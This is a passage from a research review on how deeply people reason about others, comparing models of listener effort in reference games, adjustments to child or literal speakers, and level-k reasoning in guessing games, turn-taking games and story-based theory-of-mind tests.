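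| Three RSA types, shares change during the game | −4569 |
| ACT-R, only response to failure varies | −4636 |
| ACT-R, everyone alike | −4701 |

The full model scores about 385 points better than the RSA mixture, roughly four times the combined uncertainty of the two scores. This advantage depends on letting people differ in both parameters, since a version that varied only persistence did no better than the mixture. Letting people move between RSA types during the game didn't help either, so the advantage doesn't come simply from allowing for change over time.

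A mixture model in which each person always reasons at one level is close to what the ability explanation would predict, so its worse performance is some evidence against that explanation. But the RSA types also choose in proportion to probabilities, while the ACT-R strategies give definite answers, and this could account for part of the gap. A fairer comparison would be with an ACT-R model in which some listeners lack the level-2 strategy altogether, which Duff and colleagues did not test.

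The 2025 version also let the starting values of level 1 and level 2 vary, as a proxy for differences in theory of mind. Simulated listeners who expected more from reasoning about the speaker chose the target more often. The model treats theory of mind as an inclination to consider the speaker rather than a skill in doing so. It predicts that problem-solving skill matters less when that inclination is very strong or very weak. Duff and colleagues found only a faint trend of this kind in Mayn and Demberg's data.

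### Persistence and unsolvable anagrams

The model's main prediction is that people's persistence and response to failure, measured outside the game, should correlate with their success in it. Duff and colleagues tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 149 people, whose response times were reported earlier.

To discourage guessing, the researchers left out the fillers that had no right answer and told listeners after each trial whether they had found the intended object. Eight of the easy trials also contained a hint. They used the same display as a complex trial, but the speaker meant the competitor and named it unambiguously. An attentive listener could notice, for example, that the speaker says "triangle" when she means the red triangle.

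To measure persistence, the researchers gave people 20 five-letter anagrams and a button for skipping. Five of the anagrams had no solution. The score was the time people spent on these before giving up, divided by the time they took to solve easy ones. On average, people spent about four times as long on the impossible anagrams as on the easy ones. *Individual differences in exploration and persistence* (2018) used a similar method, with word puzzles that had secretly been made unsolvable.

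The anagram score is a rough measure. It correlated at only 0.22 with the time people spent on a Raven's puzzle that had no correct answer, and people who rated themselves as persevering did not score higher.

To measure response to failure, Duff and colleagues had participants learn by trial and error which of two Japanese characters was more often correct. The worst character was correct only 20% of the time. The researchers then paired it with other characters and recorded how consistently participants avoided it. More than 40% of participants had not reached the learning targets after six rounds of training. The researchers had planned to exclude these participants, but kept them because there were so many.

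People with higher persistence found the target more often. An increase of one standard deviation in persistence raised the log-odds of finding it by 0.32. That would take a listener from 64% to about 71%, or roughly one more target in the 16 trials that required reasoning. The estimate for response to failure was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.40, so response to failure may have no effect.

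The evidence that persistence helps is stronger for simple trials than for complex ones, which need level 2. In an early report of the experiment, Duff and colleagues put the probability that persistence helps at over 99% for simple trials and 91% for complex trials. When they excluded everyone who had missed the learning targets, as they had originally planned, they could no longer detect an effect of either trait. They attribute this to the much smaller sample, which is plausible, but the finding needs to be replicated.

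There is also no direct evidence that persistence works as the model describes. In the simulation, persistent listeners respond more slowly and learn faster. Duff and colleagues found neither pattern in the experiment, though they point out that even under the model, the difference in learning should be small in a sample of this size.

### What the model gets wrong

Duff and colleagues refitted the model to the new data, and it beat the RSA mixture by an even wider margin, scoring −2524 against −3125. But the model still overestimated how accurate people were, how much they learned, and how much the two traits mattered.

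On complex trials, the model got average accuracy about right but exaggerated the effects of the traits. On simple trials, it got the effects about right but predicted far too high an average accuracy. This is because the model fills the middle of the range with listeners who do fairly well. Real listeners included one group who did well on both kinds of trial and a larger group who did badly on both, with few people in between. Duff and colleagues suggest several sources of variation that the model leaves out, some of them abilities, including memory, attention, processing speed and people's initial willingness to reason about the speaker.

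The parameters also changed between the two studies. The centre of the fitted distribution for response to failure rose from 1.0 in the earlier data to 9.1 in the new data, on a scale from 0.5 to 10. The limits of the scale cut off part of each distribution, so the averages differ less, at about 4.1 and 6.4. Duff and colleagues conclude that the parameters depend on the motivation people bring to a task and are not fixed traits.

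That is reasonable, but it makes the effort explanation harder to refute, since any improvement could then be attributed to motivation. They recognise that a theory of this sort could explain away any failure to reason, so they tie its parameters to behaviour in unrelated tasks. So far this has worked for persistence, but less well for response to failure.

### Extending the model to needless remarks

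Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, applied the same approach to needless remarks, like the one about Mary and the cashier. In another story, David sees Mary leaving a restaurant and says, "She ate there!", which may suggest that she usually only goes for a drink.

The simulated listener again starts with the literal interpretation, which fails because the remark is uninformative. It then searches for an explanation that would make the remark worth saying, and stops if time runs out. Liu and Demberg tested the model on 1,056 answers from an earlier experiment, in which 193 people each read six of 24 stories. They based each person's persistence in the model on their Raven's score. They also set starting values for each story, using people's judgments of how usual the event was and a language model's estimates of how plausible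 the possible explanations were.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Everyone and every story alike | 51.8% |
| Stories differ | 55.3% |
| People differ in persistence | 56.4% |
| Both differ | 57.3% |

The improvement is small. People drew the inference in 56.7% of the answers, including those where they considered it and then rejected it, so predicting an inference every time would have been right 56.7% of the time. The full model is more accurate by less than a percentage point, although its task is harder because it has to predict who will draw the inference and who won't.

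The study also can't separate effort from ability, because it uses Raven's scores to measure persistence. The result would have been the same if people with high scores were simply better at thinking of explanations. Liu and Demberg suggest that creativity and personal experience probably play a part too, and recommend that future studies measure persistence directly.

### How much is left for ability

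Listeners who received feedback throughout the experiment improved, but mostly on simple trials, where their accuracy rose from 62.9% in the first quarter to 73.7% in the last. If listeners always find the target when they reason and otherwise guess between the two objects that fit, they reasoned on about 26% of simple trials in the first quarter and 47% in the last. On complex trials, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same calculation gives an increase from about 12% to 18%, so by this estimate they were still guessing on roughly four out of five complex trials at the end.

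This is what we would expect if many people can't easily find the level-2 solution, but it was not a strong test. There were only eight complex trials, and someone who guessed would have been told she was wrong on only about four of them, so she had few prompts to look for a better method. She also had little to gain from finding one. A longer game with a reward for each correct answer might have produced more learning.

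Raven's scores provide the other main evidence for ability. People with higher scores did better in the game, and persistence and response to failure explained part of this link. But the scores still predicted performance after Duff and colleagues controlled for both, so something else must help with both the test and the game.

That something could be effort rather than ability. Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024), in *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, gave 300 people a Raven's test and recorded the time they spent on each puzzle. Differences in the extra time people spent on harder puzzles explained about 42% of the variation in their scores. The best-scoring quarter spent about three times as long on the hard puzzles as the worst-scoring quarter. Cheyette and Piantadosi also cite experiments in which paying people for good performance raised their IQ scores by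 up to about 15 points.

Part of this pattern may run in the other direction, since people who can see that a puzzle is beyond them have good reason to give up early. But a Raven's score also reflects some willingness to keep trying. The anagrams measured that willingness only roughly, so the part of the Raven's link they did not explain could reflect either ability or persistence that the anagrams missed.

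The results for theory of mind also changed. In Mayn and Demberg's study, people with better theory of mind chose the target more often. Duff and colleagues used one of the same two tests in the experiment with feedback and found only a trend in this direction. They speculate that feedback led everyone to consider what the speaker intended, including people who would not normally do so. That would fit the idea that theory-of-mind tests partly measure an inclination to consider intentions. A reviewer pointed out, however, that another study found a stronger link to theory of mind when the task drew more attention to what the speaker knew.

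Effort therefore probably explains some shallow reasoning, and the effect of persistence is the best evidence for it. But the model assumes that everyone could reason at level 2 if it seemed worthwhile, and the experiment doesn't test this. Ability could also mean either carrying out a strategy or coming up with it. The level-2 strategy takes at most thirteen simple checks, which most adults could surely carry out once it was explained, but coming up with it unaided may be much harder. Duff and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people may need time to work out which information to compare when they first try a new strategy. Researchers could test this by teaching the strategy to people who guess on complex trials. If these people then used it reliably, neither laziness nor an inability to follow the reasoning would explain their earlier guesses.

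Duff and colleagues also argue that low scores in the game are weak evidence about everyday conversation. If people can discover within 24 trials that reasoning about the speaker helps, they must have discovered it long ago in everyday situations. The argument is persuasive for listeners who improve during the game, but it doesn't cover those who never do. Those listeners may understand familiar implicatures well for other reasons, such as having learned what people usually mean by them.

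## Do people adjust their depth of reasoning to the person they are talking to?

A listener who could easily reason through a complex trial may sometimes be right not to. Interpreting "red" at level 2 means assuming that the speaker chose the word to be informative. If she just said the first true thing that came to mind, the listener can infer very little from her not saying "triangle".

### How doubt about the speaker changes the answer

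Let $q$ be the chance that the speaker is literal, and suppose that a speaker who isn't literal always sends the best message. On the simple trial, the screen shows a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red". Both kinds of speaker have to say "red" for the square. An informative speaker never says it for the triangle, while a literal one says it half the time, so the overall rate for the triangle is $q/2$. The listener should therefore give the square a probability of

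$$\frac{1}{1 + q/2}$$

Mayn and colleagues propose an equivalent model for listeners who doubt the speaker's ability. On the complex trial, where a red circle replaces the square, both kinds of speaker describe the red circle as "red" half the time. The same steps give the red circle a probability of $1/(1+q)$.

| Chance that the speaker is literal | Target, simple trial | Target, complex trial |
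|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Doubt about the speaker's reasoning never makes the competitor the better choice in these examples. Even a listener who is sure that the speaker is literal should pick the square on the simple trial. But she should be less confident, which matters if she can ask a question or if the triangle is more noticeable. If there is a 25% chance that the speaker is literal, she should switch to the triangle only if it seemed more than eight times as likely as the square beforehand. That threshold falls to twice as likely if the speaker is certainly literal.

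### The same message from an adult or a child

Mayn, Loy and Demberg tested whether people make this adjustment by telling some listeners that the messages came from an adult and others that they came from a four-year-old at a local kindergarten. Each listener had 24 trials, eight of them simple, and divided 100 points among the three objects. The researchers left out complex trials because a listener who can't solve a trial herself is unlikely to wonder whether the speaker could.

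In the first experiment, the children were supposedly playing scientists who sent messages to an alien. A reviewer pointed out that listeners might be doubting the alien rather than the child, so the second experiment dropped the alien and showed photographs of a four-year-old doing the task.

| Experiment and speaker | Listeners | Average points for the target | Listeners who explained the inference | Their average points |
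|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien story, adult | 40 | 70.8 | 44% | 88.0 |
| Alien story, child | 39 | 57.3 | 15% | 73.8 |
| Photographs, adult | 80 | 70.7 | 48% | 85.2 |
| Photographs, child | 80 | 62.2 | 34% | 76.0 |

When the child's message fitted only one object, listeners gave that object nearly all the points, so they trusted the child to name a colour or shape correctly. When the message was ambiguous, fewer listeners drew the inference from a child's message, and those who did were less sure of it. By a rough calculation, these two differences contributed about equally to the gap in the experiment with photographs.

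Listeners differed much more than the averages suggest. Some gave the target close to 100 points, and others stayed near 50. If the average of 71 points were one person's belief, it would imply an 83% chance that an adult picks true messages at random, which hardly anyone can have believed. In both experiments, about 41% of listeners with an adult speaker said they had guessed.

Only four or five listeners in each group mentioned doubts about the speaker. Those with an adult speaker thought the speaker might have rushed or not paid attention, while those with a child speaker wondered whether a four-year-old could reason that way. Some of them estimated the chance that the speaker hadn't thought it through and gave the competitor that many points, such as 25 points for a 25% chance. The right number would be about 11, because a speaker who picks at random still sends the better message half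 the time.

More listeners stayed near 50 when the speaker was a child, which is harder to explain, since even a listener certain that the child is literal should give the target 67 points. These listeners may have made the same mistake as people who received messages from an openly random computer program. Mayn and colleagues think it more likely that listeners reason less when the speaker is a child, and point out that those who mentioned doubts about the child still gave the target about 70 points.

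The effect also depends on how the experiment presents the child. In another version, the researchers told listeners only that the speaker was four, without the alien or the photographs, and found no clear difference from an adult speaker. They suggest that people need help imagining the child, which may be true. The result also suggests that listeners don't automatically adjust to everything they know about a speaker.

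Mayn found that a high opinion of the speaker's ability isn't enough to make listeners reason more deeply either. In late 2023, 40 listeners received messages that supposedly came from ChatGPT, and they gave the target an average of only 60 points. When the researchers then explained the reasoning and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it, the average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Many of the listeners who gave the highest rating had taken its messages literally. Some probably hadn't understood the reasoning until the researchers explained it. Others may have thought that ChatGPT could choose helpful messages but not that it would, or may have felt less inclined to work out what a program meant.

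### Learning how a partner uses words

People often have to judge how careful a speaker is from her messages alone. In an experiment from Mayn's dissertation, 97 listeners each played with two simulated partners, one informative and one literal. They had 24 simple trials and eight unambiguous ones with each partner. On each trial, they chose an object, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and then learned which object the partner had meant. The informative partner meant the target on all 24 simple trials, while the literal partner meant the competitor on eight of them.

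Listeners mostly picked the target with both partners, but they were more confident with the informative one, and the difference grew over the trials. *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, an early report of the experiment by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, found the same pattern. This matches the calculation above, by which listeners should still pick the target with the literal partner but be less confident, since a guess would be right only half the time.

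However, Mayn estimated that listeners' scores on a scale combining choice and confidence rose about four times as steeply with the informative partner as they fell with the literal one. Listeners were still learning the game, which raised their scores with both partners. With the literal partner, some went from picking the competitor to picking the target with low confidence, which counts as a rise on this scale.

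People adapted within 24 simple trials, which Mayn describes as rapid, but they were slower than an ideal listener who was sure that informative speakers never make mistakes. Such a listener would recognise a literal speaker after one surprise. The literal partner produced about two surprises in each quarter of the game, yet people's confidence changed gradually.

Listeners may also have been learning from the wrong trials. When a partner says "red" and means the square, she had no other message available, so the trial is no evidence of whether she is informative. When she says "triangle" for the red triangle, she has avoided an ambiguous message, which is some evidence that she is. Yet listeners' confidence rose after they correctly interpreted "red", with no sign of an extra rise after "triangle" trials. Mayn suggests that people judge a partner by how well their own interpretations turn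 out because this takes less effort than imagining the partner's choice. The evidence is limited, since listeners had only three of the more revealing trials with each partner, and being right could also make people more confident about the game in general.

About a quarter of the listeners didn't adapt. Some switched between the target and the competitor with both partners, as if they had never worked out the inference. Others gave almost the same answer and confidence rating throughout, even after the literal partner had repeatedly proved them wrong. This second group may not have kept track of the two partners separately, or they may have considered the target the correct answer whatever the partner meant.

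Mayn modelled the other 72 as listeners who start with a belief about how likely a partner is to be informative and update it after each trial. The model fit 37 of them best when this belief started at about 86% and returned to that value for the second partner. Many of the rest carried over some of what they had learned from the first partner. Letting the starting belief and the amount carried over differ between people raised the share of answers the model predicted correctly from 71.8% to 76.0%. But Mayn chose each person's settings from 126 combinations to fit the same answers used to measure this accuracy, so some of the gain would have appeared even if everyone had been alike.

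A second experiment used written instructions for building with coloured blocks. An instruction might ask for a green block and then a stack of three next to it, without giving the stack's colour. The natural inference is that the stack is green too. One simulated partner left out only details that the builder could infer this way. With the other partner, the inference was wrong on eight of the 12 incomplete instructions.

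The 80 builders grew more confident with the careful partner and less confident with the careless one. They were equally confident in both partners' complete instructions, so they had learned something specific about what the careless partner left out rather than simply distrusting her. They rarely guessed a different colour or height, but they typed a question in response to 27% of the incomplete instructions. They asked more often with the careless partner, although they knew that nobody would answer. Outside an experiment, asking an unreliable speaker a question is probably more useful than interpreting their words differently.

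### Who should make the effort?

People can also have reason to make more effort when their partner makes little. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, studied a task in which a speaker tells a listener which object in a grid to pick. Some cells are hidden from the speaker, so she knows that the listener may see objects she can't. If she says "the square" and there is another square in a hidden cell, a listener who forgets what the speaker can see will pick the wrong one half the time. The speaker can prevent this by saying "the blue checked square", or the listener can by considering only the objects she can see.

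In their model, each person gives the other's perspective a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. At 0, the speaker ignores the hidden cells and the listener ignores the speaker's view. At 1, each takes full account of them. Neither knows the other's weight, so each averages over the possibilities and chooses the weight that gives the highest value of

$$\text{chance of success} - \beta w$$

where $\beta$ is the cost of the mental effort. If the effort is free, full perspective-taking is best. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best weights are 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener.

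The speaker's wording explains her number. As she puts more weight on the listener's perspective, she switches from "the square" to "the blue square" at 0.235 and to "the blue checked square" at 0.325. She has then mentioned everything she can, so thinking further about the listener would take effort without improving her description. Hawkins and colleagues chose the value of $\beta$ as an illustration and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows that partial perspective-taking can be sensible, but not that people do the right amount.

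They tested the prediction about speakers with 83 pairs of people, who played 24 rounds on a three-by-three grid. In each round, the speaker typed a description of a target object in her own words, and in half the rounds curtains hid one or two objects from her. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, speakers used 1.25 more words if there were curtains. When nothing was hidden, a visible object of the same shape as the target added 0.56 words. The extra words mostly described the target's texture, and sometimes its colour. No hidden object ever had the target's shape, so the speakers were guarding against a problem that never arose. Listeners picked the wrong object in only 2.5% of rounds.

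In a second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues repeated Keysar's scripted task and added speakers who chose their own words. They confirmed that the script was less helpful than listeners would expect, and found that listeners made fewer errors as they got used to it. In the model, errors fall because a listener who learns that the speaker is doing less of the work gives more weight to the speaker's perspective.

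This seems to conflict with the experiments on child speakers, in which listeners appeared to reason less when they expected less from the speaker. But extra effort for a careless partner makes sense only when it can replace what the partner left out. A listener who can see which cells are hidden has the information she needs to make up for a vague description. If a literal speaker says "red" on the complex trial, however, no amount of thought will reveal which red object she meant.

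### What a mismatch costs

Before the experiment with two partners, Naszádi and two other AI researchers simulated mismatched levels of reasoning in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024). A simulated listener first learned words for shapes and colours from examples. It then had to find the speaker's target among five images, with or without reasoning about the speaker. The speakers knew the words perfectly and could name the shape, the colour or both. The table gives the percentage of targets the listener found.

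| Listener | Level-1 speaker | Level-3 speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 85.5 | 80.5 |
| Level 2 | 85.6 | 81.2 |

The researchers had expected matching levels to work best. As expected, with a level-3 speaker, who assumes a level-2 listener, the literal listener did 0.7 percentage points worse than the level-2 listener. But both listeners did four to five points better with the level-1 speaker, who assumed less reasoning from them and so used slightly longer messages (an average of 1.24 words with five images, against the level-3 speaker's 1.09). The listeners had learned the words imperfectly, so a second word helped even when a perfect listener wouldn't have needed it.

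Both level-2 and literal listeners also did slightly better after learning from a level-1 speaker than from a level-3 speaker. Level-2 listeners later found 84.8% of targets if they had learned from a level-1 speaker and 83.2% if they had learned from a level-3 speaker. For literal listeners, the figures were 80.7% and 79.1%.

In these simulations, a speaker who relied too much on her listener did more harm than a listener who reasoned at the wrong level. That may not hold for speakers who choose their words more consistently, because the simulated speakers had a choice sharpness of only 1. On the complex display, a level-2 listener almost never misunderstands a level-3 speaker whose sharpness is 4, so a listener who can't follow such a speaker could lose much more accuracy.

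### What a shallow answer can mean

A listener's beliefs about the speaker also make her depth of reasoning harder to measure. If she can reason at level 2 but is convinced that the speaker is literal, she should give the same answers as a level-1 listener. Franke and Degen's method would therefore place her at level 1, even though her answers reflect her belief about the speaker rather than a limit on her reasoning.

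Doubts about the speaker probably account for few of the shallow answers in ordinary reference games, where the speaker is supposedly another adult. In the two experiments by Mayn and colleagues, only eight of the 120 listeners with an adult speaker mentioned doubts about the speaker, and they still gave the target about 87 points on average. The effect could be larger if doubts make some listeners stop thinking about the speaker before they reach the inference, because those listeners would probably say only that they had guessed.

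The experiments with child speakers can't test this possibility because each listener had only one kind of speaker. A test would need the same people to interpret complex trials from both an adult and a child, without learning the answers in between. If someone found the target with the adult but guessed with the child, her guesses would be evidence of what she thinks of four-year-olds. If she guessed with both, researchers would still have to find out whether she doubted the adult too.

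## Do people reason to the same depth in strategic games and in stories?

Most listeners in the shapes game stop at level 2 or earlier. People playing strategic games for money also tend to stop after one or two steps, but people in some story experiments follow seven layers of thoughts about thoughts. This could mean people reason more deeply about characters than about partners, but researchers also count the layers differently in each kind of task.

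### Two-thirds of the average

Economists often measure depth of reasoning with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, and economists usually assume such players average 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33, so she guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. The guesses approach 0 as the level rises, and 0 is the only number that everyone could pick without anyone wishing she had picked another.

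In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 67 people play this version in groups of 15 to 18 for a prize of about $13. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody guessed 0. Nagel also ran sessions in which the target was half the average. In both versions, nearly half the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, few fell between those two numbers, and at most 10% were at level 3 or deeper.

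With a target of two-thirds of the average guess, the best guess would have been about 25. Reasoning much beyond level 2 therefore didn't help players win, and anyone who worked out the theoretical answer of 0 and played it would have lost.

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the average after each one. Their guesses generally fell, but guesses can fall without deeper reasoning because players can start from the last average instead of from 50. If that average was 30, for example, two steps take a player to about 13. When Nagel counted from the previous average, two steps remained the most common depth in the later rounds.

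### Expecting a mixture of opponents

A level-3 player in this scheme believes that everyone else is at exactly level 2, which is hard to believe of a real group. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player expects a mixture of people who take fewer steps than she does. She knows how common each kind is relative to the others, but wrongly believes that nobody thinks as far as she does. The share of people who take $k$ steps follows a Poisson distribution:

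$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues chose this distribution partly because each further step should strain working memory more, so fewer people should take it. With $\tau = 1.5$, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more.

A two-step player then believes that 40% of the others average 50 and 60% guess 33. She expects an average of 40 and guesses 27. The same calculation gives the other guesses in the last column:

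| Steps | Guess if everyone else is one step below | Guess if the others are a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 10 | 23 |

In the mixture model, a player never guesses below about 22, however many steps she takes, because she always allows for players who take fewer steps. A guess of 23 therefore suggests four steps in the mixture model but two in the other model.

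Camerer and colleagues estimated $\tau$ for 24 data sets from guessing games. The estimates had a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1.3, but they varied widely between groups. They were 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists. Some of this variation may reflect ability, but game theorists who expect to play against other game theorists also have good reason to guess lower. In a version of the game with a different theoretical answer, the estimate roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4 per person, although only 14 people played for the higher stakes.

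### Taking turns

In the guessing game, a player has to imagine many opponents at once. Hedden and Zhang (2002) studied reasoning about a single opponent with a game in which two players take turns to move through four cells. When the game stops, both receive the payoffs in the current cell. Suppose the payoffs are these:

| Cell | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
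| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

The first player can stop in A or move to B. The second player can then stop in B or move to C, where the first player can stop or move to D.

If the second player only compares B with C, he will move to C for a payoff of 4. The first player can then move to D and get 4 herself, so she should leave A. But if he thinks ahead, he will see that she would move to D and leave him with 1, so he will stop in B, and she will get only 1. In that case, she should stay in A and take 3. To see that, she needs second-order theory of mind, because she has to consider what he thinks she will do.

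Adults find such games difficult and often miss the best choice. Hedden and Zhang proposed that players form a mental model of the opponent and base their choices on it. A player who wrongly leaves A may therefore have mistakenly modelled her opponent as short-sighted. Or she may have lost track of which payoff belongs to whom. Better instructions could correct the second kind of mistake without making her reason more deeply about her opponent.

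A different two-person game shows the effect training can have. Each player picks a number from her own range and tries to match a multiple of the other's choice. For example, one player might choose from 100 to 500 and aim for 0.7 times her opponent's number, while he chooses from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times hers. She should then pick 420 at level 1, 273 at level 2 and 382 at level 3.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) gave people long instructions for this game and had them pass a test on finding the best response. About 49% of choices exactly matched level 1, 2 or 3 or the theoretical solution. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, used shorter instructions and no such test, and only 14% of choices matched. They suspect the training explains the gap. But the distribution of levels was similar in both experiments, so training seems to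 have made people's choices fit the levels more exactly without making their reasoning deeper.

Other changes may increase depth. Camerer and colleagues report that people sometimes take more steps when researchers ask them what they expect the others to do. In a study by Chong and colleagues (2005), people played 22 games and reached higher levels in the second half. But everyone played the games in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier to think through.

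### Following a story

People show much higher levels of reasoning in story tests than in strategic games. In a study by Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998), people heard stories about social situations and answered questions about what one character thought another believed or wanted. They could generally follow about four levels.

O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) consider the earlier research on such nesting seriously flawed. In their own experiments, described in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, participants coped with at least seven levels, both when the researchers described the characters' thoughts in words and when participants watched the characters interact, though watching may have been easier.

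*LEC talk Tuesday 15 December* (2015), the announcement of a talk by O'Grady, includes an example from the television series *Friends*, in which Joey knows that Monica thinks Phoebe is unaware that Chandler and Monica love each other. Readers don't have to work out this chain of beliefs, because the sentence states who believes what, in order. Someone who knows the plot can also answer many questions about it by remembering events, such as who was in the room when a secret came out, without holding the whole chain in mind.

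A listener on a complex trial starts with a single word, such as "red". Nobody prompts her to think about the speaker or describes what the speaker expects, so she has to think of asking why the speaker chose that word, and then find and compare the alternatives herself. Similarly, a player in the guessing game has to decide for herself where to start reasoning and when to stop.

The acted scenes are a partial exception, because viewers had to infer some of the thoughts from what the characters did, which is closer to ordinary social life than reading a sentence full of "thinks that". But viewers still only had to understand what happened between the characters, without working out anyone's best choice or making a choice of their own that depended on it.

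### Why the counts do not match

The tasks differ in where the count begins and in what adds one to it.

| Task | Starting point | What a further step adds | Usual depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference game, listener | Picks any object that fits the message | A response to a speaker one level lower | 0 to 2 |
| Guessing game | Picks any number, averaging 50 | Another multiplication by two-thirds | 1 or 2 |
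| Turn-taking game | Ignores later decisions | A prediction of one more decision | Trouble at the second order |
| Story test | A fact, with nobody's thoughts about it | Another "thinks that" | 4 or more |

A level-0 listener who hears "red" has already understood the word and ruled out the blue circle, whereas a level-0 player in the guessing game may not have thought about anything. Even within story tests, the number of levels depends on which mental states are counted. The example from *Friends* has three layers if we count only what people know, think or are unaware of, and four if we include the love between Chandler and Monica. A reader's own understanding of the situation could count as a fifth.

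The difference between games and stories remains when both are measured on the same scale. A level-2 player in the guessing game thinks that the others expect an average of 50. In a story, that would count as two layers at most, far short of seven. The difference more likely comes from what people have to do at each layer.

The effort each step takes also differs between games. In the guessing game, every step is the same multiplication, so someone who has noticed the pattern can go from level 2 to level 10 with a calculator, without thinking further about the other players. In the shapes game, the listener has to compare particular objects and messages, and the comparisons change with the display.

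People also benefit from agreeing in conversation, while in many strategic games they benefit from staying just one step ahead of their opponent. In the 11–20 game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than her opponent gets a bonus of 20. If a level-0 player asks for 20, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 ask for 19, 18 and 17. Against an opponent who asks for 20, asking for 19 earns 39 but asking for 18 earns only 18, so reasoning one step too far loses more than half the money.

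A listener who reasons too many levels ahead usually loses nothing. For example, on the complex trial with "red", a level-4 listener picks the same object as a level-2 listener. In the 11–20 game or the guessing game, reasoning too many levels ahead lowers a player's payoff, so her choice is even more likely than a listener's to reflect how deeply she thinks the others reason rather than how deeply she can reason herself.

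People can, however, reason somewhat more deeply when the steps are easy to see. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 12% of players asked for 19 (level 1), 30% for 18 (level 2) and 32% for 17 (level 3), so level 3 was about as common as level 2.

### Does a person's depth carry over?

If depth were a personal trait, someone who reasons deeply in one game would also do so in another. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 Ohio State University students, who played six of the two-person guessing games described above and four "undercutting" games. In an undercutting game, a player could win $10 by choosing a number exactly one below the opponent's, though against high numbers a fixed middle number won. When the numbers run from 1 to 7, a level 1 player chooses 4, a level 2 player chooses 3 and a level 3 player chooses 2.

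The researchers assigned each student to one of levels 0 to 3 or to the theoretical solution, which also covers anyone deeper. Georganas and colleagues then calculated how often the same person received the same classification twice:

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Between two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Between two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Between the two kinds of game | 27.3% | 29.4% |

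Students' levels of reasoning were fairly consistent from one undercutting game to the next, but they did not predict the students' levels in the guessing games. When one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, the order reversed in the guessing games slightly more often than it stayed the same.

Some of this instability may come from the measurements. Few choices in the guessing games matched any level exactly, so the researchers estimated most students' levels statistically, by finding which level's predictions came closest to their choices. Many students may not have been using levels at all. When the researchers changed one of these games so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did, behaviour hardly changed, and very few people made that choice. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several ways of deciding and that only some games prompt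 them to reason step by step about an opponent.

The students also took tests of general intelligence, memory, reflection and reading emotions from eyes, but the scores mostly didn't predict their levels. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, warn that separate measures of "ability" or "sophistication" can capture something other than the capacity to reason in the form "I think that you think". The test results therefore neither support nor rule out a stable capacity.

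### What players write to a teammate

Researchers can also study how people explain their choices, as Mayn and Demberg did with listeners. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had 72 students play in teams of two. Before the final decision, each player suggested a number to her teammate and wrote a message arguing for it. The computer then used one member's final decision for the whole team, so each player had a financial reason to explain her thinking well.

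Pairs of research assistants read the messages without seeing the suggested numbers and recorded the lowest level that would explain each message. They then saw the numbers and recorded the highest level that would fit both the message and its number.

In the guessing game, the suggestions averaged 36.56, almost the same as Nagel's 36.73 three decades earlier. Of the 35 people whose messages revealed where their reasoning started, only 13 started at exactly 50, and their average starting point across all 35 was 57.57. The starting point affects how many levels we count, because a player who guesses 33 could have taken one step from 50 or two steps from 75.

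The starting point mattered even more in a rearranged 11–20 game. The amounts were in a row of boxes, running from 19 on the far left down to 11, with 20 on the far right. A player won the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of her opponent's. If level 0 takes 20, level 1 takes 11, level 2 takes 12, and a player has to reach level 9 before she takes 19. Yet 47 of the 72 students suggested 19 or 20.

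Probably few of them had taken nine steps. The assistants classified 31 students as level 0 from their messages and suggestions, and only 12 of those had suggested 20. Against such players, choosing 11 to undercut 20 would earn an average of 18.7, less than the 20 anyone can get for certain. The best response to their actual suggestions is 19, and the best response to 19 is 20, because there is no box to the left of 19. If these suggestions are taken as level 0, 19 is therefore level 1 instead of level 9, and 20 is level 2.

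Wang and colleagues compared the same students across the two games. The choices students suggested in one game were uncorrelated with those they suggested in the other (−0.02). The levels of reasoning in their messages were correlated at 0.26 for the lowest level that fitted a message and 0.27 for the highest. Neither of the latter two correlations quite reached the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. If the estimates are right, depth of reasoning in one game accounts for about 7% of the variation in depth in the other.

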